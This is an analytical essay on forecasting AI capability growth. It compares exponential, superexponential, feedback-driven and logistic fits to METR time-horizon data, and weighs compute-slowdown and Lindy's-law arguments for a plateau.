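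Only two of these changes concern the curve, and together they account for about six of the 27 months. Nearly all the rest came from the part of the model that describes AI's help with research. Making the size of the shortening uncertain moved the median by only one month, even though titotal had considered that size one of the most important numbers in the model. A median hardly moves if the new values are spread on both sides of the old one, but the parameter still has a large effect on any single forecast.

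The model that replaced this one, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the April model, largely because it projects less help from AI before then. Lifland's forecast became later even though his confidence in superexponential growth doubled over the same period.

The April forecast also used a second method, which Lifland gave more weight. It starts from the point when AI matches the best people on a set of research-engineering tasks, then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps to real work. In his central estimates, horizon growth takes 18 months and the other gaps take about 24, so the shape of the curve matters less in this method. The second method gave a median of December 2028. His overall median, which allowed for factors outside both models, was 2030.

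### The paths compared with 2026

By late November 2026, the April model's central paths could be compared with new measurements. The table gives each path's 80% horizon at that date, again using Lifland's values.

| Help from AI | Exponential path | Superexponential path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | 11 hours |
| Bug fixed | 7 hours | 34 hours |
| April 2025 code | 11 hours | more than a work-year |

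METR's longest 50% horizon for public models that month was 27 hours. If the ratio between 50% and 80% horizons in its original study still holds, that corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 4.5 to 7 hours.

The superexponential path in the April code was therefore several hundred times too high, far more than measurement error could explain. The bug caused most of this discrepancy. With the bug fixed, the path is still about five to eight times too high, but a slightly longer first doubling, well within the model's range, would remove much of the remaining gap.

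Without any help from AI, the 10% shortening does better, predicting a horizon of 11 hours, about twice the estimated one. METR's measurements are often wrong by that much, and the change to harder tasks in 2026 adds uncertainty. The exponential path fits the estimated horizon more closely, but its doubling time should still be 4.5 months. METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months, which is between that and the roughly 2.5 months expected by now on the superexponential path.

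## Acceleration from AI doing AI research

Forecasters can model the process that would make growth speed up, instead of assuming that it will. The main candidate is a feedback loop in which AI does some of the research that improves AI, so each improvement helps the next one come sooner. This works like Kremer's feedback between population and technology, with AI systems supplying the ideas.

### The feedback equation

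Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much capability a company gets from each unit of computing power, and let E be research effort. A standard equation for the growth rate of A is

(1/A)·dA/dt = k·E^λ·A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns. As A rises, the easy improvements run out and the next ones take more effort.

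As long as people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire staff and buy chips. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into steady growth at r times that rate, where r = λ/β. Progress can therefore be exponential even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Because r relates the two growth rates, researchers commonly estimate it by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, as *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains.

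Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

(1/A)·dA/dt = k·A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as a power of A, and the curve is hyperbolic. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, although A has no ceiling. The table uses a β of 1 and a first doubling time of four months.

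| r | Each later doubling takes | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 27 months | 81 months | 34 years |
| 1 | the same time | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1.2 | 13% less time | 15 months | 23 months | 29 months |

With r at 1.2, the curve reaches infinity after 31 months.

A small error in r can therefore change the type of curve. Estimates of r may be too high because some algorithms help more in larger training runs, and past estimates come from years when training runs were growing quickly. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient, and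 a company with fixed hardware would get only that gain.

Davidson expects the real correction to be small, but even in this example the growth rate falls by about a quarter, which would lower an estimated r of 1.2 to 0.9.

### When computing power is fixed

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from ryan_greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

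labour^0.55 · (R&D compute)^0.45

If this product replaces E and R&D compute (the computing power a company uses for research) stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 46%. Growth is then hyperbolic only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With r at 1.2, ten doublings of efficiency would take 12 years instead of 23 months. The threshold for r would be lower if better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need.

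The formula may still be too optimistic, because it lets extra labour make up for scarce compute without limit. If every idea needs an experiment of a certain size, a company's chips limit how many ideas it can test, and once it reaches that limit, more researchers add nothing. Progress would speed up while labour was the bottleneck, then slow down as improvements got harder to find. Exponential progress could continue only if the supply of chips kept growing, and the growth rate of progress would then be r times that of the chip supply.

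### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project built this kind of feedback into the model that replaced its AI 2027 timelines model in December 2025. The new model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

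The model links time to the horizon in two steps. First, effective compute grows over time, and it grows faster as AI takes over more of the coding. Second, the horizon rises with effective compute. The first doubling of the horizon takes x tenfold increases in effective compute, and each later doubling takes d times as many as the one before. The parameter d is below 1 if doublings get easier and above 1 if they get harder.

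If d is below 1, the horizon becomes infinite after x / (1 − d) tenfold increases in effective compute. With x at 0.5 and d at 0.9, that is five tenfold increases. Going from 15 minutes to ten years of work takes roughly sixteen doublings, which require about four tenfold increases with d at 0.9 and eight with d at 1. The effective compute required is therefore about 10,000 times as large with d at 1.

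Setting d to 1 makes the horizon a power of effective compute. The horizon then grows exponentially whenever effective compute does, and only feedback from automated coding can make it grow faster than that. One reader who tried this setting on the model's website got a forecast of 2042 for the automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had a median of late 2029 at the time.

Forecasters therefore still have to choose a curve, partly through their choice of d, which has the same role as the 10% shortening in the 2025 model but applies to effective compute instead of time. They have to estimate d from the same short series of horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the relationship between effective compute and horizon is, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly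 different predictions. They add that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Modelling the feedback separately is still an improvement, because forecasters can estimate the effect of AI on research from staff records, computing budgets and experiments, none of which depend on the horizon series. If AI is not speeding up research, that part of the model should produce no acceleration, whatever curve the forecaster prefers.

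In August 2026, the forecasters added two methods that don't use horizons for setting the effective compute an automated coder needs. One is based on revenue. The other, which they prefer, is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the uplift to get the gain from AI, estimate how quickly that gain doubles, and extend the trend. This method doesn't need d, but it assumes the gain grows exponentially.

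Changes to other inputs can also move the forecast, even if the feedback stays the same. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because the forecasters changed the doubling time and the required horizon.

### Signs of feedback at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that feedback has begun is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week investigation, which used internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors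 had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

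In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. Capabilities depend on both software and training compute, so if only software has sped up, it must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI would need to multiply researchers' labour by about four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

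The agreement between ten and twelve is encouraging but weak, because the first number depends on several rough assumptions and the second on employees' impressions. Tadepalli disputes one of those assumptions. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Under the 0.55 and 0.45 formula, tripling the pace of software progress through labour alone takes 7.4 times as much labour. If compute for experiments grows by the same factor as labour, tripling both is enough.

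Tadepalli concludes that this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, since experiments use compute in addition to training compute. The distinction matters for forecasts because a company can quickly shift compute to experiments, but only until it has none left to shift.

A tenfold gain in labour is also hard to achieve, because AI would have to speed up almost everything researchers do, including choosing ideas and interpreting results, not just coding. If a fifth of the work gets no faster, the work as a whole can speed up at most fivefold, however fast the rest becomes. For a tenfold gain, less than a tenth of the work can stay at its old speed.

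Progress also sped up by a similar amount in 2024, and nostalgebraist points out that coding agents were not yet good enough to explain it. Epoch AI notes that developers increased both reinforcement learning and the computing power used to answer questions within the same few months. If Anthropic's later acceleration is a delayed version of the same change, AI may have contributed little to it. Cotra's and METR's estimates both depend on ruling out this possibility, and most of the evidence that might rule it out is secret.

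### The fall in pretraining loss

The change is much sharper in OpenAI's published data, in which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that pretraining loss fell seven times faster from early 2026. Pachocki (2026) released the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own code kept out of training. Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in training compute lowers loss by less than the last, so steady growth in compute should have slowed the decline.

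The factor of seven is large partly because loss had been falling so slowly before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then fell a great deal by GPT-6.2. Averaged over the whole period, loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year, only about twice the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

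gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that does not involve feedback. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated, and used spare computing power for several larger training runs. The timing fits, since the break in the data comes at about the same time as Spud. gw does not claim to have proved this but considers it the hypothesis to beat.

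Measurement error may also explain part of the change. The test sample is small, and OpenAI changed how its models split text into units, which can affect the scores. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph came from the way OpenAI measured loss, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

If AI-driven research had made OpenAI's models improve seven times faster overall, broad capability measures should also have changed sharply, but Epoch AI's index did not. According to Techkoll, METR hypothesized in a December 2026 note that the mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Even if the fall in loss is real and large, the data do not show whether people or AI did the research behind it, so the break adds little to the case for feedback.

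### The November 2026 forecasts

METR's findings at Anthropic strongly influenced the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone is speeding up AI progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). They estimate this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

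The update focuses on a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also put a 35–65% chance on AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

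They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight line through AI's research taste, its judgment about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential through the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can automate | late 2027 |
| Trend in the research speedup per point of Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
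| Davidson's simple model of software feedback | 2027, if feedback leads to an explosion |
| AI Futures Model, limited to simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The latest date comes from an exponential and one of the earlier dates from a straight line, because the methods extend different quantities. The straight line includes the faster recent rate of progress but no further feedback. So the move to 2027 depends mostly on whether the recent rate is real and will last another year, and it doesn't require a hyperbolic curve.

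The forecast of February 2027 is less robust. Lifland and colleagues based it only on simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which had been very unlikely under their model. The result therefore depends on the most extreme combinations of parameters. If AI accounts for half of the doubling instead of 80%, the speedup is only 1.4-fold, and many less extreme simulations would qualify. The forecast also moved later when they added the requirement of a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, because progress then had to accelerate less steeply to reach 1.7-fold. They have several ideas about why their model was wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

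### Distinguishing feedback from other causes

Acceleration from a one-off gain should eventually fade. One commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* thought the recent acceleration might come from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale. If the catch-up ended soon, the time horizon would return to its old growth rate, less than a year ahead of the old trend.

Feedback with r above 1 should instead keep speeding up progress. In the earlier example, software would be improving 1.6 times as fast after a year with r at 1.2, but only 0.7 times as fast with r at 0.8. These rates differ by a factor of about 2.4, which is similar to the uncertainty in METR's present estimate for Anthropic, so a year of data might only just distinguish them. Even if progress slowed, AI might still have contributed, because feedback with r below 1 also fades.

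To separate the effect of feedback from that of higher spending, forecasters need to know how much compute each company uses for research, as well as for training. They could then subtract the progress that the extra compute would have produced on its own. The subtraction requires a formula for how labour and compute combine, and the result can change a lot depending on the formula chosen. Davidson asks companies to publish how much their new algorithms help when training compute stays constant, which would remove one source of error from estimates of r.

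Companies could also measure AI's contribution directly by giving some randomly chosen research projects less access to AI and comparing their progress with the rest. The test would have to last long enough to include choosing ideas and running experiments, because faster coding does not necessarily make the whole project faster. It would also have to keep the compute for each project the same, or the result would again mix the effects of AI and spending.

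## Logistic curves fitted to AI progress

Accelerating progress can still end in a plateau, and Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI may be close to one. They fitted a logistic curve (or sigmoid) to METR's time horizons and found that its inflection point had already passed. New models soon far exceeded the curve's ceiling. The height of that ceiling had depended heavily on measuring the curve's errors in minutes instead of logarithms.

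### A sigmoid through 15 models

Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for the 15 models METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The sigmoid had three parameters: a ceiling, a growth rate and an inflection date. They chose the values that minimized the mean squared error, with horizons measured in minutes.

The best-fitting curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025 and a mean squared error of 27, which means it is typically off by about 5 minutes. METR's exponential has a mean squared error of 340 and is typically off by about 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues concluded that the data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth.

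The paper gives no figure for the ceiling, but anyone can estimate it from METR's public horizons, which *AI Doubling Rate* lists for all 15 models. A sigmoid refitted to that list has a ceiling of about four hours, an inflection point in late July 2025, and almost the same error as the original. Moving the inflection point back to 6 June lowers the ceiling to about 3.6 hours and makes the fit only slightly worse. Higher ceilings also fit nearly as well. With a ceiling of 6.7 hours, the typical error rises from about 5 minutes to about 6.

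The inflection point falls in mid-2025 because horizons were then growing by a steady number of minutes each month. They rose by about 12 minutes a month from o1 to o3, and by about 11 a month from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A sigmoid is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the best fit puts that point near the middle of this period.

### Minutes or logarithms

METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizons themselves. Measuring both curves' errors in minutes therefore favours the sigmoid, just as it favoured the hyperbola that one forecaster fitted after GPT-5. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "not fair" for this reason.

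When errors are measured in minutes, four of the newest models (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) account for about 96% of the exponential's squared error. All four had horizons 25 to 46 minutes longer than the exponential predicted. The exponential scored badly because recent growth was faster than the long-run rate, which is hardly evidence of a plateau.

Fitting both curves on the same scale is a fairer test. In the table, the errors of 27 and 340 come from the paper, and the other values from refits to METR's horizons. The last column gives the typical error as a ratio, so an estimate that is double the actual value counts the same as one that is half of it.

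| Curve | Scale used for fitting | Mean squared error in minutes | Typical miss as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Minutes | 27 | 16-fold |
| Exponential | Minutes | 70 | 1.8-fold |
| Exponential | Logarithms | 340 | 1.4-fold |

Fitting the exponential in minutes removes about six-sevenths of the sigmoid's advantage. The sigmoid still fits better on that scale, by enough to outweigh BIC's penalty for its third parameter. But it fits the early models badly, because errors on such short horizons barely affect a fit measured in minutes. It puts GPT-4's horizon at about half a minute instead of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-2's at less than a thousandth of a second instead of 2.4 seconds.

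On the logarithmic scale, the sigmoid fits no better than an exponential, because the best-fitting ceiling is infinitely high, which turns the sigmoid into an exponential. Leaving out the models before GPT-4, which METR measured mostly on very short tasks, gives the same result. This result explains how METR could place a logistic curve's inflection point far in the future, while Ge and colleagues found one in the past.

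Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists original estimates of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 (95% interval 2.5 to 10.3) and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (95% interval 81 to 411). Both intervals extend by roughly a factor of two in each direction, but the first is 8 minutes wide and the second is 330 minutes wide.

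A fit to values in minutes gives a five-minute miss the same weight for both models. The BIC comparison has the same weakness because it assumes that errors are about the same size in minutes throughout.

### Base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a plateau. They treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the capability of the underlying base model:

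h = c₁ · b(t) · (1 + c₂ · r(t))

Here h is the horizon, b is the capability of base models, and r is the quality of reasoning, which is zero for models that do not use it. Both b and r follow sigmoids, and c₁ and c₂ set their contributions. In this account, base models improved exponentially while developers scaled up data and model size, then levelled off as further scaling became too expensive. Improvements in reasoning kept overall capability rising, but they will level off too.

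Ge and colleagues fitted this model to the successes and failures on METR's tasks instead of to the time horizons METR calculates from them. The base curve's fitted inflection point is 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve's is 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off.

The inflection date for base models is an indirect estimate because almost every model in the data from after November 2024 uses reasoning. The fit has to divide each model's performance between the base model and reasoning. The inflection date for reasoning was still four months away when the preprint appeared, so the estimated ceiling for reasoning depended only on data from before the inflection.

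The single sigmoid and the two-part model are fitted to the same 15 AI models. The sigmoid puts the inflection point of overall capability eight months before the preprint, but in the two-part model, reasoning, the main source of recent growth, is still speeding up.

To check their choice of sigmoids, Ge and colleagues tried two other shapes for b and r. The mean squared error was 204 with sigmoids, 512 with splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomials), and 2,875 with exponentials. They took this as a sign that, within their model, sigmoid growth is more plausible than exponential.

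However, the exponential version becomes an ordinary exponential when c₂ is zero, and an ordinary exponential can achieve an error of about 70. The error of 2,875 is so large because the fitting method did not minimize errors in minutes, so it is poor evidence against exponential growth. The sigmoid version also beats METR's exponential, but it uses six parameters for the trend instead of two, and Ge and colleagues say this comparison is not rigorous.

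### A theorem about products of sigmoids

In the paper, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler model, in which capability is the product of a fixed number of technologies. The technologies follow equally steep sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Capability in this model grows exponentially at first. Between the first and last inflection points, it keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. After the last inflection point, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

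The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Suppose capability is the product of five technologies, each of which grows at 10% a year, continuously compounded, until it approaches its inflection point. Capability then grows at about 50% a year at first, about 40% once the first technology has levelled off, then 30%, and so on down to zero.

The plateau follows from fixing the number of technologies. Each one has a ceiling, so their product does too. The proof uses no data about AI and cannot show that new technologies will stop arriving. If they keep arriving, growth can continue indefinitely even though each one levels off. For example, if developers introduced a new technology every two years and each eventually made horizons ten times longer, horizons would double about every seven months on average, which is METR's long-run rate.

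The theorem also matches recent progress poorly, because the growth rate in its simplified model can only fall, whereas growth in METR's time horizons has sped up since 2024. Growth can speed up in the model fitted to the data because that model adds 1 to its reasoning term, which lets reasoning contribute almost nothing at first and then raise the growth rate as it improves. The theorem leaves out the 1, so it does not describe the fitted model exactly.

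Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes progress will plateau without major breakthroughs. They leave it to others to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely. They say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They consider continued exponential growth plausible.

ICML, a machine-learning conference, later published a version as a position paper. This version has the same goal and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is stronger than the analysis can support.

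### The forecasts compared with later models

A measurement published before the preprint cast doubt on the ceiling. On 19 December 2025, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes (4.8 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5. Ge and colleagues' data end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days before Opus 4.5. The interval for Opus 4.5 was wide enough to include a four-hour ceiling, so this result alone did not refute the fit. But when it is added to the other 15 measurements, the best sigmoid again becomes an exponential, which has no ceiling, even when the fit is in minutes.

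Claude Opus 4.6 was a clearer test. Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, four days before the date on the preprint. AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reports that METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. Even the bottom of that interval was above the fitted ceiling, and the corrected estimate of 12 hours is about three times the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the study first in a list of forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too soon.

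The table compares later horizons with the refitted sigmoid and with an exponential fitted to the logarithms of the same 15 horizons. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last row uses METR's newer, harder tasks.

| Model | Release date | Measured horizon | Sigmoid | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 2.9 hours | 2.2 hours |
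| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.0 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.3 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Longest horizon among public models | November 2026 | 27 hours | 4.0 hours | 7.8 hours |

Both curves predicted too short a time horizon for every model. For the first three models, the exponential was further off than the sigmoid because it continued the average growth rate since 2019 and missed the recent acceleration. When Opus 4.6 came out, the two curves were less than half an hour apart, and the model's horizon was about four times what either predicted. That result was strong evidence against the sigmoid's ceiling, but it did not support the long-run exponential either.

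Part of the gap comes from METR's change of tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion would put it at a little over six hours, still about half of Opus 4.6's estimated horizon.

The alternative analyses in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gave estimates for Opus 4.6 as low as 5 hours 9 minutes, which is below the adjusted ceiling. So Opus 4.6 alone did not completely rule out the sigmoid. Horizons of 16 and then 27 hours are much harder to fit under that ceiling by choosing a low estimate, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours on the older tasks unreliable.

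The two-part model also failed, although its plateau was higher. It put the inflection point for reasoning in early June 2026, when its forecast was still close to METR's exponential, which was then at about 4.4 hours. Reasoning would have been at half its ceiling, so further gains from it could at most have doubled the horizon. With some remaining growth in base models, the plateau would have been about ten hours or less. Opus 4.6 passed that level four months before the predicted inflection point.

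These failures rule out a plateau at a few hours, but not a higher one. They also leave open whether reasoning is a separate technology with its own curve. Epoch AI found a separate trend for reasoning models, which supports dividing progress into parts, as Ge and colleagues did, but does not show when the reasoning part will level off.

Some other S-curves are still compatible with the new measurements. The saturating curve in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* almost never reaches a one-month horizon, and a 27-hour horizon is well short of one month.

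## Predicting a plateau before the data bend

Forecasters on both sides of the plateau debate accept that exponential growth in anything physical, including the computing power behind AI, must end. A series that hasn't bent yet gives almost no information about when its growth will end, as the failed sigmoid forecast by Ge and colleagues showed. To predict when a plateau will come, forecasters need information from outside the series, such as a limit on one of the inputs, the age of the trend, or the results of similar forecasts.

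### Limits on computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how slower growth in compute would affect METR's trend. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, so by the feedback equation their efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of that compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, then

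growth rate of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

Here γ, estimated at about 0.45, is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% increase in training compute. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to check whether γ is constant. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose along nearly straight lines with similar slopes over about four orders of magnitude in compute. The lines flattened slightly at the high end of compute. Two families are also not much evidence.

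The model also assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. With estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter much more, and the model rules out the feedback in which better software supplies more AI researchers. If METR is right about the causes of Anthropic's acceleration, this assumption is already doubtful.

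Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth stays close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown delays a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

Delays are longer for more distant milestones. If the old trend would have needed s more years after the slowdown began, the delay is

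s · (old growth rate / new growth rate − 1)

A slowdown to half the old rate therefore delays a milestone by one year if it was one year away, and by ten if it was ten years away. Milestones that AI passes before the slowdown are not delayed. Starting from the 27-hour horizon measured in November 2026, growth at even METR's long-run rate would reach a one-month horizon by about mid-2028, so the four-year delay for that milestone looks out of date.

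Slower growth in compute lowers the slope of the trend but does not give it a ceiling. Suppose that horizons double every 7 months while compute grows 3.55-fold a year, the recent rate according to *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025. With a constant γ, other growth rates would have these effects:

| Growth in compute per year | Horizon doubles every | Growth in horizon over ten years |
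|---|---|---|
| 3.55-fold | 7 months | about 140,000-fold |
| 2-fold | 13 months | about 670-fold |
| 1.4-fold | 26 months | about 23-fold |
| None | never | none |

Only the last row is a plateau. A ceiling could also come from diminishing returns, if γ falls as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues tried this as a check, using

ln h = constant + b · (C^ρ − 1) / ρ

with C for compute and a negative ρ. As C grows, C^ρ shrinks towards zero, so the horizon approaches a limit. In this version, the slowdown delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. That already looks too pessimistic, since 27 hours is only about half a doubling short of a 40-hour week.

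The date of the slowdown depends mostly on how long training budgets can keep growing. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a leading training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030 if costs kept rising at their recent pace. According to the post, the second figure is out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop rising, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute might grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at the slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

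One commenter on the post expects progress to slow some time after compute growth does, because companies need time to learn how to use larger training runs and can keep finding better algorithms for a while with the chips they have. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress might not look much slower until 2031 or 2032.

Construction times could slow growth even if the money is available. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent chips almost at once and buy them in half a year, but needs one to two years for a large data centre and four to five for a new chip factory. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of waiting. On the 2025 trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but the longer waits delay that to about 2035. These waits can shrink, though, as when xAI built its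 Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Power and chips are less likely to be the limit this decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and concludes that neither energy nor chip production is likely to stop compute from growing at current rates before then. The report expresses much less confidence that investment will continue. Leading companies can also get more compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share at 10–15% at the end of 2025, so even taking every chip would have given OpenAI a one-time gain of seven- to tenfold.

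Investors will probably keep funding AI if it keeps getting more useful. Forecasters therefore can't predict when investment will slow without making assumptions about the trend that the slowdown is supposed to bend.

### The age of the trend

In May 2026, Scott Alexander proposed in Astral Codex Ten that people who don't trust any model of AI progress use Lindy's law as a default. The law holds that a process will continue, on average, for about as long as it already has. Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and gives a 22% chance that it will end within two years.

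The figure follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend lasts T years in total, the fraction already over is 7/T, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend ends within two years if T is less than 9, which means that more than 7/9 of its life is over. The chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. More generally, a trend that has lasted a years will last at least s more with probability

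a / (a + s)

For seven years and two more, this is 7/(7+2), or 78%.

The probability falls to one half when s equals a, so a seven-year-old trend has a median remaining life of seven years. The mean is infinite because the probability shrinks too slowly as s grows. The same trend has a 1% chance of lasting almost 700 more years, and such long lifetimes dominate the mean.

Lindy's law therefore can't hold for both the median and the mean, as Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out. If the mean remaining life equals the age, the chance of surviving two more years is (7/9)², or 60%. Ord also describes a version in which a trend's robustness drifts up and down at random, and the trend ends when it falls below a threshold. These versions give quite different answers for a seven-year-old trend:

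| Assumption | Chance of ending within two years | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean remaining life equals age | 40% | 2.9 years | 7 years |
| Median remaining life equals age | 22% | 7 years | infinite |
| Robustness drifts at random | 12% | 21 years | infinite |

Alexander's wording, "on average", fits the first row better, but his 22% comes from the second.

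The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott tested the second version. In 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, he gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. In 1993 he calculated 95% ranges for the 44 plays then running on Broadway. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within their ranges. But such ranges are wide. For a seven-year-old trend, the 95% range runs from about two more months to 273 more years.

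The main objection, made by Caves (2000) in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, is that Gott's formula requires a prior in which the probability of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T. This prior treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, and anyone who knows more about the process should use a different prior. For a woman celebrating her 50th birthday, for example, the formula gives a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves argues that in a more conventional analysis, learning that something has lasted seven years only rules out shorter lifetimes, and the rest of the forecast comes from prior knowledge.

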